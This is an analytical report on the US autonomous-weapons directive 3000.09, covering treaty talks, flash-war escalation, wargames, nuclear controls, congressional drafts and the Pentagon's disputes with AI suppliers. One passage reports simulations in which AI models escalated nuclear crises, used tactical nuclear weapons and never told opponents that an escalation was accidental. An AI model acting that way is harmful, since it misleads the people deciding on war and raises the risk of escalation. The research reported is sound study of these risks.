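The United States opposes a binding treaty and prefers voluntary commitments. In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated functions can help weapons strike military targets "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". This is a reasonable objection to banning every autonomous weapon, but a weaker one to the ICRC's proposal, which would still allow precise autonomous weapons that attack equipment. Under that proposal, however, countries would lose any benefit from autonomous weapons that distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people can.

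American diplomats have offered several alternatives. In 2021 they proposed a nonbinding code of conduct, which Human Rights Watch says won little support. In November 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and a year later 58 states had endorsed it. Like the directive, the declaration depends on each government to judge its own conduct.

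Support for a treaty has grown, although the published counts measure different things. The Congressional Research Service lists about 30 countries that have called for a pre-emptive ban. In 2023, Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 that wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. By November 2026, the Stop Killer Robots coalition had recorded 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The 98 include governments that might accept fairly mild rules.

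The Geneva talks began informally in 2014 and moved to a formal group of government experts in 2017. They operate by consensus, so a few countries can block a treaty that the majority supports. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law already covers these weapons.

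The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 128 member states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument" and will decide later whether it should be binding.

Accounts differ on who blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia, while Jurist and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) name both Russia and the United States. Under the consensus rule, either country's objection would have been enough.

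Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both views have some merit, because the experts are now to draft a text, but the countries that opposed a treaty can still insist in 2028 that the text be voluntary. Even if they accept a binding one, a protocol to the convention binds only the countries that join it, so the United States could stay out and continue to approve autonomous weapons under its own rules.

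## Does the directive restrain weapons that could escalate a conflict?

The Geneva talks are unlikely to produce a treaty before the end of 2028, so for now each country decides alone how far to automate its weapons. Rivals' weapons may still react to each other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the danger a "flash war", in which an error by one country's automated defenses sets off attacks and counterattacks too quickly for people to step in. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not mention escalation. Several of its provisions could slow escalation, but they mostly address weapons that go wrong, and a flash war could start between weapons that work as intended.

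### The worry and the sceptics' reply

The idea of a flash war comes from the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and amplified ordinary price movements. The market soon recovered, but deaths in a flash war could not be reversed, and nobody could suspend a battle as an exchange suspends trading.

Faster combat could also pressure leaders who still make every important decision themselves. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Horowitz and Scharre wrote with a colleague, argues that forces with autonomous weapons could react faster in each engagement and eventually fight whole campaigns faster. Some Chinese scholars expect a "battlefield singularity", when combat outpaces human decisions. Leaders might then lose the time to think carefully, and careful thought makes them more likely to step back from nuclear war.

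Sceptics reply that commanders do not want weapons they cannot predict. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz observes that many predictions of nuclear danger from AI assume militaries will act against their own interests. Leaders usually want to keep control of escalation, and militaries want systems that work. He adds that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to American forces adopting it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in Sentinel Colorado that the public often underestimates how cautiously the US military approaches new technology, and that commanders want their missions to succeed.

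The directive is good evidence for this view. The Pentagon adopted it without any treaty requiring it to, and it requires the testing, limits and operator training that a cautious commander would want anyway. But the sceptics' argument is much stronger for a weapon that behaves erratically than for one that reliably does what its owner expects. A reliable weapon could still escalate a conflict, because a commander can predict exactly how a ship's defenses will respond to an approaching missile without knowing how the other side's defenses will react to that response.

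### Provisions that could slow an escalation

The limit on time and area restricts how far a mistake can spread. If a commander confines a drone to one bay for two hours, it cannot pursue a retreating patrol boat to its home port the next morning.

A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must stop or get operator input, which gives people a chance to reconsider. In the 2023 text, those limits include "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so a commander worried about escalation could limit a weapon to two engagements before it needs further input. The directive does not require such a cap, and without one, growing violence alone would not trigger the requirement to stop or get input.

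Tests against adaptive adversaries could show whether an enemy can deliberately cause a weapon to fire. The Office of Senator Gallego warned in June 2026 that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents with hastily fielded American weapons, because the United States could lose access to an ally's bases after a deadly accident. A test team could imitate this by steering an unarmed boat toward a weapon as if to attack it.

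The Under Secretary for Policy takes part in both senior reviews and is better placed than a weapons engineer to ask how China or Russia would interpret a new system. The working group, which includes the Joint Staff's strategy directorate, must help the reviewers consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests", which plainly include avoiding an unwanted war.

Escalation is not among the points that officials must verify. Those points appear to be minimum conditions, because the Department of Defense also has the officials "consider" each weapon for approval. An official could therefore reject a weapon because it might start a war, even if it met every condition. But the directive does not require anyone to discuss escalation, so officials could approve a weapon without doing so.

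One of the Department's AI principles comes closer to restraining escalation. It calls for AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", which would include an unwanted battle, and for people to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. But a weapon can detect a failed sensor much more easily than it can detect that a rival government has misread the weapon's last action. The principle also does not cover defenses that run on simpler, hand-written rules.

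### Thirty seconds to override

Suppose a missile flies toward an American warship at 800 meters a second, and the ship's radar first sees it 24 kilometers away:

24,000 meters ÷ 800 meters per second = 30 seconds

The operator has less time than that. Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile 8 kilometers from the ship, a point it reaches 20 seconds after the radar first detects it. An interceptor that averages 1,000 meters a second takes 8 seconds to get there, so it must launch at the 12-second mark. If the software takes 4 seconds to track and classify the missile, the operator has 8 seconds to look at the screen, decide whether the software is right and, if it isn't, stop the launch.

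Waiting longer would give the operator more time but let the missile get closer, and might leave no time for another shot if the first missed. If the missile flew low and the radar first detected it at 12 kilometers, the ship would have only 15 seconds in total and could not intercept it at 8 kilometers.

Supervised defenses against such attacks are exempt from senior review because, given these numbers, a crew that had to approve every shot might lose the ship. Shooting down a real missile is also unlikely to provoke anyone, because it carries no people and whoever fired it has already attacked.

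The danger comes from shooting at something that is not attacking, because killing a rival's pilots in peacetime could start a much larger fight. A patrol aircraft flying at 200 meters a second takes two minutes to cover the same 24 kilometers, which gives the crew enough time to call it on the radio. But if the software classifies the aircraft as a missile, the crew may feel they have only seconds, as the Patriot crew did before they shot down the British Tornado in 2003.

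A designer could limit automatic fire to objects flying faster than most aircraft. That would protect many pilots, but it would also leave the ship more exposed, because some anti-ship missiles fly no faster than an airliner. Choosing between those risks is partly a political judgment, and the exemption means the Under Secretary for Policy may never be asked to make it.

### How two patrols could start a battle

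Suppose an American patrol and a rival patrol meet two kilometers apart in disputed waters. Each has crewed ships and armed uncrewed boats. Neither commander wants to fight, but both have switched their defenses to automatic because relations are tense.

| Time | Event | Treatment in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An American uncrewed boat swerves around a fishing net, toward the rival patrol | Steering is not a use of force |
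| 3 seconds | The rival's software classifies the turn as an attack and switches on targeting radars | The directive does not bind other countries |
| 6 seconds | American software classifies the radars as preparation for a launch and jams them | Non-lethal jamming of equipment needs no senior review |
| 9 seconds | The rival's software classifies the jamming as the start of an attack and fires a missile at the boat | The directive does not bind other countries |
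| 12 seconds | The boat's supervised gun destroys the missile, then fires at the vessel that launched it | Supervised defense of an uncrewed vessel needs no senior review |
| 15 seconds | Sailors on the rival vessel are dead, and its sister ships fire on the crewed American ships | Supervised defense of a crewed ship needs no senior review |

No American weapon malfunctioned. The gun hit the vessel that had fired at the boat, as the commander intended, so this was not an "unintended engagement" under the 2023 text. Each action took seconds and stayed within the patrol area, so the requirement to stop or ask an operator never applied. The people supervising the gun could have stopped it, but a missile was already on its way by the time they looked at their screens.

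This is inadvertent escalation, in which both sides did what they meant to do but neither meant to start a battle. The directive focuses much more on accidents, such as a gun firing at the wrong boat. Preventing accidents still matters because an accident can start the same sequence.

A simple model shows why testing one side's weapons cannot settle the matter. Suppose the American defenses answer every hostile act with 0.9 times as much force, which by itself would make a fight die down. If the rival's defenses answer with 1.3 times as much force, each full exchange multiplies the violence by:

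0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17

At six seconds per exchange, the fighting would be almost five times as intense after a minute. If the rival's figure were 1.1, the product would be 0.99 and the fighting would slowly subside. Real weapons do not respond in such exact proportions, but the outcome still depends on both sides' software, and the American testers can examine only their own.

They can test their defenses against a simulated rival, which the directive's requirement to look for emergent behavior would encourage. But the simulation would be based on intelligence and guesswork, since the rival keeps its software secret and could change it shortly before the patrols met.

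If a person had to approve the first lethal shot at anything other than an incoming missile, this sequence would probably stop at 12 seconds. The gun could still defend the boat against missiles, but it could not sink a crewed vessel without a person's approval. The 2023 directive allows the Navy to build the weapon this way but does not require it.

Agreements between countries could help earlier by making the swerve less alarming. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a wargame at CNAS about encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who ran it, argued that existing rules are inadequate. Some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting a lookout, and others cover only ships and aircraft with crews. Horowitz proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under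 which militaries would share information about their autonomous systems.

### Cyberattacks and targeting software

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, which include some of the fastest systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that defenders against automated cyberattacks have to let machines respond, because waiting for a person would cause critical delays. It also warns that cyberattacks and counterattacks can lead to serious escalation. A program that automatically responded to an intrusion by disabling a rival's air defense network would need no approval under the directive, even though the rival might think an air raid was coming.

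Software that recommends targets is slower but can still shorten the time people have to reconsider a war. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) cites a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said American forces used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours during the fighting with Iran. That averages one target every 2.9 minutes. Many teams presumably worked at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target. But a government trying to judge whether its opponent wanted a limited conflict would have had little time between strikes.

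INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes how decision-support software can narrow human judgment even though people keep the authority to decide. The pace leaves them less time to reflect, and how the software ranks and frames information partly determines which choices they consider. A commander might approve the tenth strike on a list without noticing that it hits a headquarters the enemy regards as off limits. The directive would not cover the program that put the headquarters on the list.

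### What wargames have found

The best-known evidence for inadvertent escalation is a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues for the research organization RAND. The game was set in a future East Asia dominated by China, with Japan, South Korea and the United States trying to offset Chinese power. Every side had autonomous weapons. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

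The Sasakawa account gives the moves in order:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision software.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises with their ships' missile defenses set to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
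4. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard.
7. China fired missiles at their fleets, causing casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory.

In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalled that the game's first human deaths "really raised the temperature". She said the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

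The moves do not look much like a flash war. The automatic missile defenses, which most resemble the weapons exempt from senior review, drew no reaction during the exercises. The Americans' confusion about the blockade and China's willingness to attack uncrewed targets seem to have mattered at least as much as speed. The decision to sink the submarine came after Japan and the United States had concluded that China's behavior was unacceptable.

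The game also weakens the sceptics' argument in one respect. Players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, so a commander who prefers to keep people in control might still switch to automatic mode in a crisis because the other side would notice.

RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side of its wargame. China relied more on machines to decide and had more people exposed to attack. But the American and Japanese approach let China choose when to escalate. If real commanders saw the same drawback, they might give up some human control to regain the initiative.

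RAND called its study exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often such a conflict would escalate. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that claims about flash wars rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games that do not test them. CSIS ran two crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. It randomly split them into two groups facing the same fictional nuclear rival, but only one group knew how much AI the rival used. In the opening crisis, the two groups' choices did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and more than 60 percent of players in each group combined different kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military moves.

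This is weak evidence against flash wars. With about 15 players in each group, the games could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25 percent of one group choosing an option and 75 percent of the other. CSIS also scripted the rival's moves and varied what players knew about the rival's AI, so the games did not test how weapons react to each other. Some players worried that a highly automated rival might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, much as the software in the patrol example misclassifies a swerve.

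A larger experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), examined how people respond when an autonomous weapon kills by mistake. In it, 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts advised the President during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Each team recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The President then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among Chinese maritime militia.

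The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and they also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations. If experts naturally avoid unreliable weapons, the teams with the inaccurate one should have been noticeably more cautious. The study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but its results don't support the sceptics on this point. The teams' response to the misfire did vary with whether China seemed to want escalation or a return to the status quo, so it was not automatic.

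Other research suggests that uncrewed weapons can calm a crisis. Erik Lin-Greenberg compared how wargame players responded to losing drones and to losing crewed aircraft in similar situations. According to The Forge, an Australian military education site, players retaliated less aggressively after losing drones. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg calls this logic "remote-controlled restraint", since leaders who lose no people face less pressure to hit back. But the same logic may have made China more willing to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft in the RAND game. Lin-Greenberg's study also concerned remotely piloted aircraft, which cannot start a fight without their pilots.

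The newest games use AI models as the players, so their results apply more to decision software than to autonomous weapons. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played out 21 nuclear crises, and in 18 of them the game made at least one move more escalatory than the model had chosen. The models never told their opponents that an escalation had been an accident, and opponents tended to attribute it to hostile character or intent. People make the same mistake in real crises, so advice from such a model might reinforce it.

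Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations, but the game's design may account for much of this. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis run at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The models avoided war in the two versions where they set their own goals, but used nuclear weapons in the third, where one side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause, but their result suggests that anyone testing decision software should vary its orders as well as the software.

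None of these studies connected two real defensive systems and measured how they reacted to each other. A flash war remains a plausible way for a conflict to escalate, but public experiments have barely tested it.

### Nuclear weapons

The 2023 text has no separate rule for nuclear weapons. On its wording alone, a nuclear-armed drone that chose its own targets would go through the same senior review as a conventional one, and the Deputy Secretary could waive that review in an emergency. The commitments to human control of nuclear weapons are in other documents.

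In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for both "informing" and carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use. Human involvement in informing those decisions matters because a false warning can be as dangerous as an unauthorized launch. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a malfunction rather than a real attack.

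Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A later administration can replace a posture review, and an understanding between two leaders is not a treaty. But some lawmakers have proposed a statutory ban.

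The Trump administration has also said it supports human control over nuclear weapons. But according to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his group could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and communications.

These promises do not cover conventional weapons that might frighten a rival into using its nuclear weapons. Horowitz explains that a country may adopt more dangerous nuclear postures if it fears losing a fast conventional war before its leaders have time to think. It might plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack, or let local commanders fire without further orders. He expects countries to take fewer such risks when they are confident that enough of their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

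An American drone that hunts mobile missile launchers could undermine that confidence even if it never made a mistake. Some of the launchers might carry nuclear missiles and look the same as the others. The directive's reviewers would have to check whether the drone could tell launchers from civilian trucks, but not whether destroying the launchers might lead the enemy to use its remaining nuclear weapons first.

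### Does the directive cause restraint or record it?

Senior officers describe stricter limits than the directive does. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told an audience in May 2026 that there would "always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence". *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’* (White and Schogol, 2026) reports that he compared AI weapons to a stone thrown from a sling, because the thrower must trust the stone to hit its intended target. His statement matters because the directive gives his command the same duty as the military departments to design weapons for human judgment.

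The directive does not require a human in the loop, so it cannot be the source of Bradley's promise. He based the promise on the law of armed conflict and on the need for confidence in a weapon, which is very close to how the sceptics say commanders think. On this evidence, the directive mostly records a preference commanders already had.

It is less clear what the promise rules out. In March, according to Small Wars Journal's *US House Armed Services Committee Hearing* (2026), Representative Jason Crow asked Bradley whether anyone had decided to give drones lethal autonomous authority. Bradley answered that American forces use weapons with some autonomy every day, such as infrared-guided missiles, and that there is "always a human in the kill chain". A person who launches a drone to search for targets is also in the kill chain, so Bradley's answer would be true whether or not officials had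 approved such drones.

Bradley also told the committee that "abundant lethal autonomy" was both a threat and something his forces could exploit. In April, Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026) described the command's search for new technology, including autonomous maritime systems. None of this breaks his promise, but the promise restrains a weapon less as the weapon does more after launch.

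Some officers use the directive's terms. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Schogol that what matters most is whether the people in command and at the controls keep "appropriate human judgment" when they use force. The directive has evidently influenced how people in the military talk about autonomy, which may affect what they ask of engineers, but it is harder to show that any commander held back a weapon because of it.

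The restraint also depends on what rivals do. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, said that American adversaries are developing weapons that fire automatically when they detect movement. If commanders came to believe that human control was causing them to lose battles, their preference would change, and the directive would let officials approve the weapons those commanders wanted.

Even then, the directive would have some effect of its own. Engineers would have to build in limits on time and area, and one unconvinced official could hold up a new offensive weapon unless the Deputy Secretary granted a waiver. The directive would do much less to restrain the automatic defenses in the patrol example, which commanders already trust and which can reach a disputed sea without senior review.

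## Who can change the directive, and what could hold it in place?

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 still appears to be in force. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. The Department's official list of directives still showed the 2023 text, without amendments, in August, and no new version had appeared publicly by early December.

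A replacement could exist without being public. The Department of Defense cleared the 2023 text for public release, but NSPM-11 does not require the Department to publish a replacement. It seems more likely to be late than secret, because American diplomats have relied on the directive in Geneva for years and could hardly cite a secret text.

### What the President ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addresses the directive in one sentence, which requires an update and then a yearly review by the Department. The update must ensure that the Department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy.

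That general policy could support different drafts. One part calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Another requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. Officials could cite the first part to justify abolishing the senior review, or the demand for reliability to justify keeping it.

The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". Its closest wording is an accusation that foreign competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Department could therefore keep the human judgment standard, reword it or drop it, and still claim to have carried out the order.

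The memorandum could even make the directive stricter, because it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. A drone that hunts radars after jamming has cut its radio link would have difficulty meeting that definition, although officials can approve such a drone under the 2023 text if it stays within its time and area limits. Banning these drones would fit poorly with the White House's wish for speed, so the drafters would probably read the definition loosely or apply it only before launch.

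Nobody outside the government can enforce the deadline, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court against the United States. A later president can also easily replace the memorandum. NSPM-11 itself rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed less than two years earlier.

### How the Department changes the text

The Under Secretary for Policy's office is responsible for the 2023 text. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary can replace or amend it without a vote in Congress or a public comment period.

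A short amendment could matter as much as a full rewrite. The directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior approval only if they attack "materiel targets". If the Deputy Secretary deleted the word "materiel", a supervised gun that defends a base by selecting people as targets would no longer need that approval.

Section 251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of modifying the directive. A new version could take effect the day the Deputy Secretary signs it, before the committees learn of it. They could then hold hearings or withhold money, but the law doesn't let them veto the change. The later laws on approvals and waivers also require only that the Department report what it has done.

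The Department can also weaken a rule by neglecting it. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO audit, published in October, of how well developers follow six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Department memo. GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

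Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the principles rest on a memo rather than "a department instruction". A directive has more authority than either, but people still have to apply it. The division that helps teach the responsible AI principles had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February. The survey was small and some projects were at an early stage, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. The Department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, on staffing and on clearer responsibilities, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

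A reorganization may force an amendment even if the White House stops pressing for one. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If the command developed its own weapons, the directive's drafters would need to add it to the organizations that must design weapons that allow for human judgment.

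### Gallego's objections to the timetable

A week after the President signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to question the 90-day deadline. In the letter, which his office released, Gallego doubted that anyone had sufficiently analyzed how the changes might increase the risks to American troops and to the country's ability to project power abroad.

Gallego was also concerned by the memorandum's aims of removing barriers to deployment and adapting commercial or open-source AI. Open-source AI is risky in a weapon because an enemy can download the same model and search for images that make it misidentify a target. Gallego asked how the Department would balance rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths.

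Some of his questions went beyond the directive's current scope. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by an AI system's targeting recommendations, which the 2023 text mostly does not cover. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that took over the Pentagon's drone program, had staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June, about ten weeks before the new version was due.

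Ninety days is probably enough to clarify a definition. The Department had a working group that knew the directive well, and its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had told senators in May that the policy needed updating. Gallego's objection is stronger against a rewrite of the testing rules, because weaker tests may have no visible effect until a weapon fails.

A weapon can take several years to develop, so with a yearly review, the Army might get its first approval under one version of the directive and request its second under a version two or three updates later. Frequent updates would let the Department correct mistakes sooner, but they would make it harder for engineers to know which requirements the finished weapon would have to meet.

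### The Senate's draft

Congress could take some of these decisions away from the Department by putting the directive's rules into a statute. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act that would do so. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the language came from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

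The draft would require the Department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also put the existing senior review into law and require weapons and related AI systems to have these features:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or to terminate an operation
- a fail-safe that enables manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
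- records of the data and logic behind target selection

Under the Senate draft, the Department would have to ensure that people exercise judgment, while the directive requires only that designs *allow* them to. The draft keeps the vague word "appropriate", but an inspector could check most of the listed features without deciding what that word means.

The supervision feature could be hard to apply. In Horowitz's example, a missile finds its own target in a jammed area, and no operator can watch or redirect it. If a weapon only has to allow supervision when communications work, that missile might qualify once engineers gave it a data link. If someone must be able to supervise a weapon until impact, the law could rule out many homing missiles American forces already use.

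Records of target selection would help investigators most after an accident. If a drone struck a bus, they could retrieve the image its software had analyzed and the confidence score for identifying the bus as a missile launcher. They would learn less about why the software misidentified the bus, since the recorded "logic" of machine-learning software might be little more than a score.

The draft's incident repository and its new duties for the operational test office would depend on having enough skilled staff, which a statute cannot supply.

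The draft contains one outright prohibition, on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. It would write into law a promise that now rests largely on policy documents. The prohibition would not stop the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, as a separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed on 2 June would. It also would not seem to cover software that falsely warned a president of an incoming attack, as long as the president made the decision to launch.

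In other respects, the draft supports the Pentagon's plans. Like the Coons-Reed bill, it encourages the Department to use more AI and autonomy, and another section would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

### The House's draft

The House Armed Services Committee's draft gives the Department more discretion than the Senate's. It orders the Department to update the directive and to consider many of the issues in the Senate's text, but it is less specific about the result. The Department might still satisfy the House's version if it considered a termination function for every weapon and then decided against it, whereas the Senate's version would require the function.

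The House's text would nevertheless cover a wide range of software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Department would need guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. This would include software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them. A program that recommended a building as a target would be covered even if an officer made the decision and a crew fired an ordinary guided missile.

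Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said military planning normally involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. An AI system may account for the same factors, but it can be almost impossible to understand how it produced its answer. Clark said the Department had used many such systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran.

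William Bender, a retired Air Force general and the service's former chief information officer, also favors oversight by Congress, but he warned that loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved would be a challenge. His concern applies more to the Senate's draft. If Congress wrote a particular method of manual control into law and engineers then found a safer one, they might have to wait for an amendment before it could be used. Under the House's draft, the Secretary could revise the guidelines without returning to Congress, but could weaken them just as easily.

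### Where the final bill stands

Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212.

The Senate had not begun to debate its own version. A motion to move toward debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against, because it needed 60. MeriTalk reports that Senate Democrats voted against it, although two senior Democrats had written most of the bill's language on autonomous weapons. LegiScan's *US SB4784* shows further motions to take up the bill through 27 July.

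Later documents suggest the act was still unfinished in the autumn. In November, *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the annual spending bill by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, still referred to the defense act by its Senate bill number. On 30 November, the leaders of the Autonomous Warfare Command project wrote that if Congress did not pass the legislation they needed, the Secretary could delegate "available authorities as necessary". They would have had less reason to plan for that if Congress had already decided whether to pass it.

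A delay of this length is fairly common. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has enacted the annual defense act an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October. If the Senate passes a version, negotiators must still reconcile it with the House's, and they could drop either chamber's provisions on autonomous weapons. Bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

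### "Any lawful use"

A company that supplies AI to the Pentagon can also try to hold a limit in place through its contract. Hegseth moved against such limits on 9 January 2026, when he ordered the Department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Later that month, in a speech at SpaceX, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". By alignment he meant roughly how well an AI system does what people want.

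A contract that allows "any lawful use" sets a lower standard than the directive, because many of the directive's requirements have no equivalent in law. If the Army fielded an autonomous drone without senior approval, it would breach the directive but might not break any law. A supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would then have little contractual basis to object.

The Department defends the clause by arguing that decisions should rest with Congress, the President and the commanders who answer to them, because Congress and the President answer to voters and a company's executives do not. A commander who relies on an AI model also needs to know that its maker will not withdraw it mid-operation over a policy disagreement. That concern is reasonable, but it applies more to sudden withdrawal than to a limit both sides accepted before the operation began.

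### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic refused more openly than any other company. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the company was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon, but would not allow the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most advanced AI systems were then "simply not reliable enough" to power them. His objection could therefore lapse if the technology improved enough, unlike the ICRC's objection to weapons that target people.

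The Department replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that no company should dictate how it makes operational decisions. The first point does not fully answer Anthropic, because the directive allows officials to approve such weapons and Anthropic was asking for a firmer limit.

In practice, the two sides may have been close. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Department is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model within an autonomous weapon, and Horowitz doubted that a weapon powered by such a model could pass the senior review. The two sides disagreed mainly over who would judge the model's reliability and whether the limit would stay in place if the Pentagon's officials or policies changed.

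In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, and it threatened Anthropic's business with other defense contractors. The Arms Control Association called the Pentagon's actions "unprecedented" and coercive.

Anthropic sued. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably acted unlawfully by punishing the company for publicly criticizing it. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

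Both rulings were temporary, and they concerned the government's retaliation more than the limit on weapons. Lin accepted that the Department was free to stop using Claude and buy another company's model. So a supplier that wins such a case may escape punishment without gaining influence over how the Pentagon uses AI in weapons. Its limit applies only to its own product, and the Department can look for a competitor that accepts different terms.

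### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the break with Anthropic. The company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes and published some of the terms, two of which concern autonomous weapons.

The first term bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Its scope therefore depends on whatever policy is current, and it has little effect under the 2023 directive, which does not generally require human control. The term would become much stricter if a new version required a person to approve every target. If a new version instead dropped the human judgment standard, the term might cover almost nothing beyond what the law required.

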